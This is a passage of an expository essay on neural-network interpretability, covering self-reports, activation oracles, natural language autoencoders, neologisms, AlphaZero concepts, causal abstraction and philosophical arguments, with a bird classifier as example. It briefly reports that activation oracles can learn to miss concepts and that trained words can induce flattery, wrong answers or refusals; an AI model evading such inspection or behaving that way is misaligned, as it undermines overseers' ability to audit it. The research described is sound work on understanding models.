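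Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, may have the beginnings of a way to tell good self-reports from bad ones without already knowing the truth. They trained models to make decisions that followed an unstated preference, and some of the models could then report the preference accurately without having been trained to. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for deciding and the parts that mattered for reporting were more alike than in the inaccurate ones. Haiku's adding and its talk of carrying would presumably score badly on this measure. The setting was narrow, but the check has the advantage that it doesn't depend on understanding the report.

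### Translating activations into English

Perch can't describe itself, but a second model might learn to describe it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models on explanations that researchers obtained by other means. For example, if a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the model should answer "city names". *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which the model receives activations in place of some of the words in a question and answers in plain English. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make such a model miss particular concepts even when the activations contain them. If an oracle for Perch never mentioned harshness, that would therefore be only weak evidence that Perch ignores it.

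Training on known answers has another drawback, which is that somebody must know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that English takes the place of the dictionary. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few lines of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for coming close, and the usual score is

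share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

so that always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two copies first practise on summaries of the text that the target model was reading, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, they suggested that it had taken the writer for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In a test with a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line included a plan to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout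 the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme.

However, the descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations from text that doesn't exist, and longer training did not make these rarer. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring words more reliable than ones that appear once. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since extended the method. Some of their extensions reduce false claims, and others let the method draw on several layers at once. They also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit.

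Šekrst and Geld think there is a more basic problem than accuracy. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs to know which state the text is about, and a text can identify a state without explaining what it does. Suppose a verbaliser for Perch wrote "a peregrine calling over wind at a quarry, which the network recognises by its speed". The first half might be enough to rebuild the activations, so the second half, which is the explanation, could be false without making the reconstruction worse. In the couplet, the change in the model's rhyme supported the description, which the reconstruction score could not have done. Šekrst and Geld therefore recommend marking the explanatory part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the model.

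This method would be hard to apply to Perch anyway, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, and Perch cannot produce text. Someone would have to train a separate language model to describe Perch's activations, probably starting from written descriptions of bird calls. That model would then tend to use birders' words whether or not they fit the activations.

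Even a tiny private code can be hard to translate. In *Neural Babel*, a small experiment from 2025, one network sent another a list of 12 numbers to indicate which objects in a set to pick. The rules were as simple as "red and circle", and the receiving network picked correctly over 99% of the time. A translator with a 13-word vocabulary got only 38% of the rules exactly right. Much of the failure was bad grammar, because the translator chose each word separately. Of the translations that made sense, 71% picked out the right objects. So most of the meaning was probably translatable, and the experiment provides little evidence about codes for which people have no words.

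### Making new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for such cases. They expect machines' concepts to differ from people's, even where the two appear to match. A researcher who calls a unit the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas an invented name reminds the researcher that what the unit tracks is still unknown. A good new word would also be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and an intermediate vocabulary needs much the same qualities.

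Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can describe anything if one uses enough of them. They reply that someone who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument for new words, but it shows only that doing without them would be cumbersome, while the paper's title claims it would be impossible.

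The researchers teach a language model a new word, or neologism, by adding one embedding, the list of numbers a model stores for each word. They put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new embedding, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. The model's existing weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

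Most of Hewitt and colleagues' first experiments taught a human concept to a model. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses far more varied. In one experiment, they instead tried to learn Gemma's concept of "good" by training a word on the responses that Gemma had rated best and worst. Requests for extremely "good" responses produced gushing recipes, which Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Requests for extremely "not good" responses tended to produce refusals, and the average rating was 3.2.

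Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked whether a model can define a word it has learned in this way. They trained words for seven simple concepts, questioned Gemma about each, and had a second model condense the answers into a description. To test the description, they put it into the request in place of the word. The scores show how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed:

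| Concept | New word | Gemma's description of it | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So Gemma could often describe a word from which it had learned only behaviour, while Haiku did less well at describing its own arithmetic. But the test measures whether a description has the right effect, which an inaccurate description can also have. The description of the word for wrong answers included misspellings and random strings of characters, and it produced worse answers than the examples it was supposed to describe.

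Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma gave for the one-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and the same request made another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much briefer. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They make it risky to read a model's self-description literally, because a familiar English word can affect a model in a way that no dictionary would predict.

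Six of the seven concepts in the table are things people can ask for in a few plain words, and the seventh is a verbal tic. A harder test used a property with no everyday name. A response had this property if a stronger model assigned it a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with a new word for the property, compared with 28% when it had only examples in the prompt. This shows that a word can convey one model's concept to another. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn to recognise the same property.

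### Four grandmasters and a chess program

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They tested whether they could teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

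They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations, so for one position they could compare the line it preferred with lines it considered worse. They then looked for the simplest direction that was always stronger in the preferred line:

make the sum of the sizes of v's entries as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

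Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines, and v is the concept. If the plan was to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Other positions where the same v separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

Most directions that come out of this are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if another program could learn it. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

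Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. They never saw a name or a written description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
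| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. With only four players and no comparison group, this is far from conclusive. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, though Schut and colleagues think players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

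The concepts the grandmasters learned are hard to put into words. In one position, most players would press the attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. For another concept, they say it may not be clear what the examples have in common. One grandmaster still improved from zero out of four to two out of four on that concept, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

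### A word for something nobody can define

One could try the same with Perch. Suppose someone found a direction that raised the falcon score and matched no word in a field guide. They could give it an invented name, such as "skrell", and play birders twenty clips in which it was strong and twenty in which it was weak. If the birders then agreed on which new clips were skrell, "because it was skrell" might be the best available answer to "why did Perch classify this clip as a falcon?", even if none of the birders could define the word.

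The lack of a definition is not a serious objection, since most people would struggle to define "red" or "harsh" without pointing to examples, and nobody minds when a birder uses those words. A bigger danger is that the word would only rename the label. If birders called a clip skrell exactly when they thought it was a falcon, the explanation would be empty, like saying that a pill causes sleep because it is a sleeping pill. The word would have to apply to other sounds too, perhaps to some woodpeckers and a squeaking gate, and Perch's falcon score should be higher for those than for similar sounds that aren't skrell. Someone told that an edited falcon call had become less skrell should also be able to predict, before running Perch, that its score would fall. Boge's concept proxies, which stand in for a concept only some of the time, would show up here as sounds for which the birders' use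 of the word didn't match Perch's score.

A word that passed these tests would explain the label, but less fully than "fast" would. "Fast" relates to other things people know, so an engineer could work out that a recording played at the wrong speed might fool Perch. With "skrell", the engineer would have to listen to recordings to find out what might fool it. To dispute the label, the quarry's owner would have to listen to the forty clips or trust somebody who had.

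## How can a higher-level account be tied to the units?

Anyone who explains a falcon label by calling the sound fast, or skrell, is making a claim about what happens inside Perch. For the claim to be true, the word has to correspond to something the units do, and what they do has to affect the label in the way the explanation implies. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true, that is, when a simple model with a few named variables correctly describes a more complicated system.

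Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the theory into a test for neural networks. They write down the simple model, propose which units hold the value of each of its variables, and then swap values between inputs to see whether the simple model and the network change in the same way.

Their example is a network that adds three digits. Suppose someone thinks that it first adds two of them and then adds the third to the subtotal, and that a certain group of units holds the subtotal. To test this, one runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and saves the activations of that group. Then one runs it on 1, 2, 3, overwrites the group with the saved activations, and lets the network finish. If the account is right, the answer should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. In general, for any two inputs x and x′,

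network's output on x, with the group's activations from x′ = simple model's output on x, with the variable's value from x′

If this holds for every pair of inputs, the group does the same job in the network as the subtotal in the simple model. A probe might also find traces of the third digit in those units. But if the swapped run still adds the original 3, nothing later in the network uses those traces.

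Geiger and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The examples used sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", and the simple model worked out the logical relation between matching phrases step by step. They tried a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap agreed with the simple model. For almost every step, they found a sizeable set, though it never included all the examples. The sets were much smaller in a weaker network, which got 46% of the answers right, compared with BERT's 88%. Probes had found information about the relations almost everywhere in BERT, but the swaps agreed with the simple model in only a few places.

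### Swapping a jay into the toy network

In the toy network, the falcon call gives the two hidden units activations of 1.14 and 0.42. The jay-like call (0.9 for harsh, 0.2 for fast, 0.6 for rising) gives them 0.52 and 1.06. Copying values from the jay-like call into the falcon call has these effects:

| Copied from the jay-like call | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Falcon share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 90% |
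| h1 only | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 57% |
| h2 only | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 | 56% |
| Both | 0.52 | 1.06 | −0.54 | 17% |

The label depends on the difference h1 − h2, which neither unit encodes by itself, so it changes only when both values do. Copying h1 alone from the jay-like call left the label at "falcon", as did copying h2 alone. If h1 were a "harsh and fast" detector that decided the label by itself, copying it would have changed the label to "jay".

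One can still swap the difference alone if one describes the two activations by their difference and sum. The falcon call has a difference of 0.72 and a sum of 1.56, and the jay-like call has −0.54 and 1.58. Giving the falcon call the jay-like call's difference while leaving its sum unchanged makes the activations 0.51 and 1.05, and the falcon share drops to 17%. Swapping in only the jay-like call's sum leaves the share at 90%. So the difference passes the test perfectly, and the sum has no effect on the label.

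Apart from a change of scale, switching to the difference and the sum rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Trained networks need a similar rotation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. Researchers found no group of units that held the result of either check, but they found both results after rotating a layer's activations. They used a program that repeatedly adjusts the rotation to make as many swaps as possible come out as the simple model predicts.

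### An accurate variable that explains nothing

"The label was falcon because h1 − h2 was positive" passes every swap test, but nobody would accept it as a reason. h1 − h2 is the falcon score minus the jay score, divided by three, so the sentence only means that falcon scored higher than jay.

Perch has a variable like this for every pair of species. For example, its falcon score minus its jay score is a weighted sum of activations, and swapping that sum between two clips would exactly swap the difference between the two scores. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so a variable can be perfectly faithful to the network without explaining anything about its decision.

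Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that people usually explain an event by its closest causes. This works badly for a classifier, because the closest cause of a label is almost the label itself. They also describe a stricter standard, advocated by some researchers, that requires an explanation to follow the causes all the way from the input to the output.

This is possible in the toy network because the short formula for the falcon's lead uses named inputs. But even here, the birdwatcher's words don't correspond to separate steps in the computation. A call rated 0.95 for harsh, 0.38 for fast and 0 for rising produces the same two activations, to two decimals, as our falcon call with its speed of 0.8. The rest of the network therefore can't distinguish a fast call with a slight rise from a much slower one with no rise. Speed does affect the label, but an explanation in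 which the network stores the speed in its hidden layer and uses it later would be false.

One can also train a network to pass the swap test for a simple model chosen in advance, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes. Like a concept bottleneck, this is an option only for a new bird classifier.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-known account of a network's computation from input to output is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It describes a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers wrap round after 112, as hours do after 12 on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it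 began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a position on a clock face. To be precise, it turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and it stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles for a and b with a formula from school trigonometry:

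cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single clock barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and the hand ends almost where it started. The network adds up the scores from five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

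Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. A formula with a single value of k fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units well, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any of the five values of k from the output seriously harmed performance, whereas removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. So the account is short, its steps have names, and it predicts what happens when someone changes the network.

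Several things made this possible. Mathematicians already had the right vocabulary, since splitting a signal into waves is a standard technique. The researchers could check every possible input. Training penalised large weights, which pushed the network to discard memorised answers, and grokking did not happen without the penalty. The researchers also did a great deal of manual work, which they doubt would scale to larger models without automation. A falcon classifier has few of these advantages, since no formula defines a falcon's call and nobody can list every possible recording.

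Networks learn multiplication modulo a prime number just as well, but researchers who looked for waves in those networks found every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, so the researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 can be found by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the units are described in terms of these exponents, they fall into neat groups again. The apparent mess came from the researchers' choice of terms, and the same could be true of a bird classifier that looks hopeless today. However, the right terms for multiplication were already in textbooks, and those for a bird classifier may not be.

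It is less clear how far an account of one network applies to others. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in an image generator that does addition with pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can add in quite different ways, and looks for a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share.

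### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

A single network may also fit more than one account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could try almost every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for the first without the second and for the second without the first. These accounts conflict because their intermediate steps are different.

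Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for parts that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each part, they listed every way of interpreting its units as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part, or about 45,500 in all. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where every swap of activations had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

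As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the swap test. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one account under the swap test.

The swap test is clearly the stricter of the two, but many accounts still pass it. XOR may be an unusually easy target, because it has only four combinations of inputs and so an account has little to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of accounts fell, but adding functions beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. Perch has to separate thousands of classes, which should rule out many accounts, but it also has far more units from which accounts can be built. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which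 is closer to a real classifier, had 3,209 perfect sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

### When the map does the work

The swap test also depends on how freely one may redescribe the activations before swapping. In the toy network, a rotation was enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible redescription is allowed, however convoluted, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

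The theorem's main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then do the algorithm's work itself by looking up the input, computing the value of the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, inserting activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables and that every output can be reached from every layer.

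The toy network violates the main assumption, since a fast call and a much slower one can produce the same two activations. No map could recover the speed from those activations. Perch's layers are much wider, so this protection may not apply to it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". The simple model has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, nearly all swaps gave the right result, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Earlier results with sparse autoencoders were reason for the same caution.

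When the maps were limited to rotations, only the fully trained model got nearly all swaps right, and the score rose roughly as the model learned the task. The flexible maps also failed a simple check, because few swaps worked when the test sentences used names that had not appeared while the map was being learned.

### How to choose

Restricting the maps to rotations is therefore an obvious remedy. It makes sense because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so the network can easily use anything that a weighted sum can pick out. But it assumes that networks store information in a form that rotations can separate, which may not always be true. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's size, which no rotation can separate. They knew of no such case for a variable in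 a large language model. The restriction also doesn't solve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, who found their many accounts by matching groups of units directly, without even a rotation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They think a network may well implement an algorithm in a thin sense without the algorithm explaining much, because an explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike. If we think the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, we expect the child to do the same with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, our account was wrong or too broad.

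This seems the most useful of the replies because it gives researchers a test to run. They could look for a "fast repetition" variable in Perch using only falcons and jays, then keep the map fixed and try swaps between woodpeckers and crickets. A map that had only memorised the training clips would fail, as would a variable that only distinguished falcons from jays.

Another reply is to prefer the shortest account. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give this idea a mathematical form. An account divides the network into parts, and its cost is

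length of the wiring diagram + length of the parts' descriptions + length of the translation into human terms

The best account is the shortest one that is faithful enough. A faithful account must contain enough detail to rebuild each part it covers, within a set tolerance, so "this part is a mathematical function" doesn't qualify. Dividing the network up differently is an improvement only if it shortens the diagram and the descriptions of the parts by more than it lengthens the translation.

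The toy network has ten weights, while the formula for the falcon's lead has three coefficients with names that birders know. The formula is much simpler, even with a note about the calls for which one of the units drops to zero. For Perch, a new division might be much simpler than the diagram but produce parts like "skrell", which take forty recordings to convey.

Unlike causal abstraction, this approach doesn't need a simple model to start from, which matters because nobody has one for falcons. Its weak point is how it scores the translation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shorter accounts are better if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that are easier for people to understand. But to choose such a code, someone has to know which parts those are, which is most of the original problem. Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity can settle the matter, and ask whether one should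 reject a completely different account because it has one more unit.

The remaining option is to accept several accounts. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If we want explanations only for prediction and control, having more than one doesn't matter much, and Dennett would presumably agree.

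Checking a network's percentages as well as its labels rules out some rival accounts. The toy network's label is "falcon" when h1 − h2 is above zero, which is equivalent to h1 ÷ h2 being above one as long as both units are active. Under that condition, swapping either quantity always gives the right label. But halving both activations of the falcon call leaves the ratio unchanged and lowers the falcon share from 90% to 75%, as the difference account predicts.

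The choice between rival accounts matters to the quarry's owner only if they give different predictions about something outside the network. For example, an account based on wind and one based on the call would give different predictions about a windless recording. If two accounts give the same predictions for every recording and every change to the network, the owner has no reason to care which is correct.

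### Units as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) links units to words in a different way. It treats each unit as a reason that counts for or against statements such as "this is a picture of a 3". A unit can count for several statements at once, so the account allows for polysemantic units.

The method needs a collection of sample inputs. A unit's reasons vector is the list of its activations on those inputs. To find out how strongly the unit supports a statement, one starts by treating all the inputs as equally likely, then multiplies the probability of each by *e* raised to the unit's activation on it. The strength is half the natural logarithm of the change in the statement's odds:

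strength = ½ × ln(odds afterwards ÷ odds before)

Suppose the collection contains only our falcon call and the jay-like call. The odds of "falcon" start at 1. The activations of h1 on these calls are 1.14 and 0.52, so the odds rise to *e* to the power of 0.62, and h1 supports "falcon" with a strength of 0.31. For h2, the strength is −0.32. The falcon score doubles h1 and subtracts h2, so its strength is 2 × 0.31 − (−0.32) = 0.94.

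For a group of units, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the units' vectors. In the toy network, this gives the hidden layer a strength of −0.01, as if it had almost no bearing on whether the call is a falcon's, although the layer completely determines the label. This happens because plain addition produces h1 + h2, which had no effect in the swap test. The strengths of single units look more informative here than the total.

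Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their method on a classic network for handwritten digits. They changed the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit, pushing each activation far in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the label every time. They could also steer the network towards one particular digit, which is more impressive because large changes can disrupt a network in many ways. Steering worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten units in the last layer reversed about 98% of the correct classifications.

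The method takes little compute because it only requires running the network on the samples. It could rank Perch's units by how strongly they support "this is a falcon", but that would raise the same difficulty as h1 − h2, because a reason for "falcon" may not be a reason in a birdwatcher's terms. It would be better to test "this call is fast", if the sample clips were rated for speed. The weights connect the reasons of one layer to those of the next, and Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open whether the resulting network of reasons can be condensed into one that people could understand.

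## Is there an argument that no higher-level account can exist?

Méloux and colleagues found far too many accounts of one tiny network, but several philosophers and scientists think larger networks have no good account above the level of their units. Most of their arguments concern a complete and exact account of everything a network does. An explanation of one falcon label can be much more modest, so an argument might be right about whole networks and still not apply to it.

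### Below the level of concepts

The oldest of these arguments comes from connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, was interested in intuition, by which he meant skills such as perception and fluent speech that people use without consciously following rules. Recognising a falcon by ear is a skill of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

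1. Intuition works like a network whose units affect each other according to simple numerical rules.
2. Each concept that people use to describe a task corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns.
3. These patterns affect each other in complicated ways, which an analyst can usually calculate only approximately.
4. So a complete, formal and precise description is generally feasible only at the level of units, and not at the level of concepts.

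Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis and did not try to prove it. The second premise has held up well, since superposition is a version of it. The third premise doesn't hold for every trained network, because the account of the network that adds numbers on a clock face was very nearly exact.

The conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because Smolensky expected people to find descriptions in terms of concepts. He thought these would be incomplete, informal or imprecise. "Harsh, fast and level in pitch" is all three, but it is still a good reason. He compared traditional models of the mind with classical mechanics, and networks with quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is only approximately true, but astronomers can use it to explain why an eclipse happened when it did.

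An imprecise description needs a warning about where it fails. For example, anyone who knows that the toy network's short formula fails when a hidden unit drops to zero can use it safely.

One of Smolensky's examples, a network that turns English verbs into the past tense (such as "go" into "went"), suggests that an intermediate vocabulary is possible. Its inputs are features that describe how a speaker makes the sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", rather than whole words. Linguists have such concepts, though few other people do, so something can lie below everyday concepts and still have a name. But the network's designers chose its features in advance, so the example doesn't show that a trained network will develop nameable features by itself.

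### Sixteen sentences and four hidden units

Two years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used networks to argue against the existence of beliefs. People normally assume that beliefs are distinct and that each can affect a person's reasoning separately. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which he used.

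Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training data. They then argued:

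1. If the network stored separate beliefs, one could ask which of them caused a particular answer.
2. In fact, every answer depends on many weights, and every weight helps to store many sentences.
3. So the question makes no sense for this network, and nothing in it corresponds to a separate belief.

They concluded that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as people ordinarily think of them don't exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way. A similar argument about Perch would be that speed has no separate place in the network, so it makes no sense to claim that speed caused the falcon label.

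Ramsey and colleagues concede that their network might store the sentences separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to critics to show that this is likely. But the network may also have a higher-level structure that doesn't involve separate sentences at all, and the codes they used for its inputs suggest one. They represented each animal and each property by eight digits:

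| Property | Code | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | 4 |
| Paws | 00110011 | 4 |
| Fleas | 00111111 | 6 |
| Legs | 00111100 | 4 |
| Scales | 00110000 | 2 |
| Fins | 00001100 | 2 |
| Gills | 00000011 | 2 |

The code for every property of dogs and cats has at least four ones, and the code for every property of fish has two. The third digit of the animal's code is 1 only for fish. So one rule correctly answers all 16 sentences: answer "true" for a fish if the property has fewer than four ones, and for any other animal if it has four or more. The rule also works for the two untrained sentences, and two hidden units would be enough to implement it.

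If the network learned this rule, it didn't store 16 beliefs for anyone to find. Each answer could still be explained briefly by whether the animal is a fish and how many ones the property has. Swapping activations between sentences could test that explanation. The network may have learned something else, but the example shows why failing to explain a network in one set of terms is weak evidence that no other terms would work.

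Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether the pattern of activation in the hidden units could be the belief. For "dogs have fur", the four units had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. They rejected this because people keep beliefs for years without using them, whereas a pattern of activation disappears when the next sentence arrives. The objection is fair for beliefs, but "fast" describes one call, so whatever represents it only has to last while Perch processes the clip.

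The philosopher Andy Clark replied that analysing patterns of activation can recover higher-level structure. His example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its designers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, averaged the activations of its 80 hidden units for each letter-sound pair, then grouped the most similar averages. Vowels and consonants fell into separate groups. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained the network from different random weights, the groups were much the same even though the final weights were very different.

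Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", and found widespread differences between its weights and those of the first. They inferred that networks which store the same fact need have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights. The NETtalk result answers this point, since it suggests looking for common features in how activations are grouped instead. However, the groups show only that the activations distinguish vowels from consonants. As with a probe, an intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses the distinction.

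Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures*. He thinks that attributing a belief to someone comments on their whole range of skills, so no single part of the brain has to correspond to the belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly points out that quantum physics has not vindicated our everyday ideas about tables and chairs, which doesn't mean that there are no tables or chairs. These are good defences of talk about beliefs, but they help less with the falcon. If "fast" only summarised Perch's behaviour over many clips, it would be a functional description and would not show how Perch arrived at this label.

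### Too much to fit in a paragraph

Other arguments are about length. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reason along these lines:

1. As far as anyone knows, people can only understand something in a meaningful way if it has a compact description.
2. A network that copes with a complicated world must contain a great deal of information about it, most of which nobody can compress.
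3. So people may never understand such a network after training, and would do better to study how it learns.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a lot that a strong player needs. Image classifiers seem to be more like Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, which would fill 2,000 pages at fifty to a page. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the world is full of facts that can't be worked out from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

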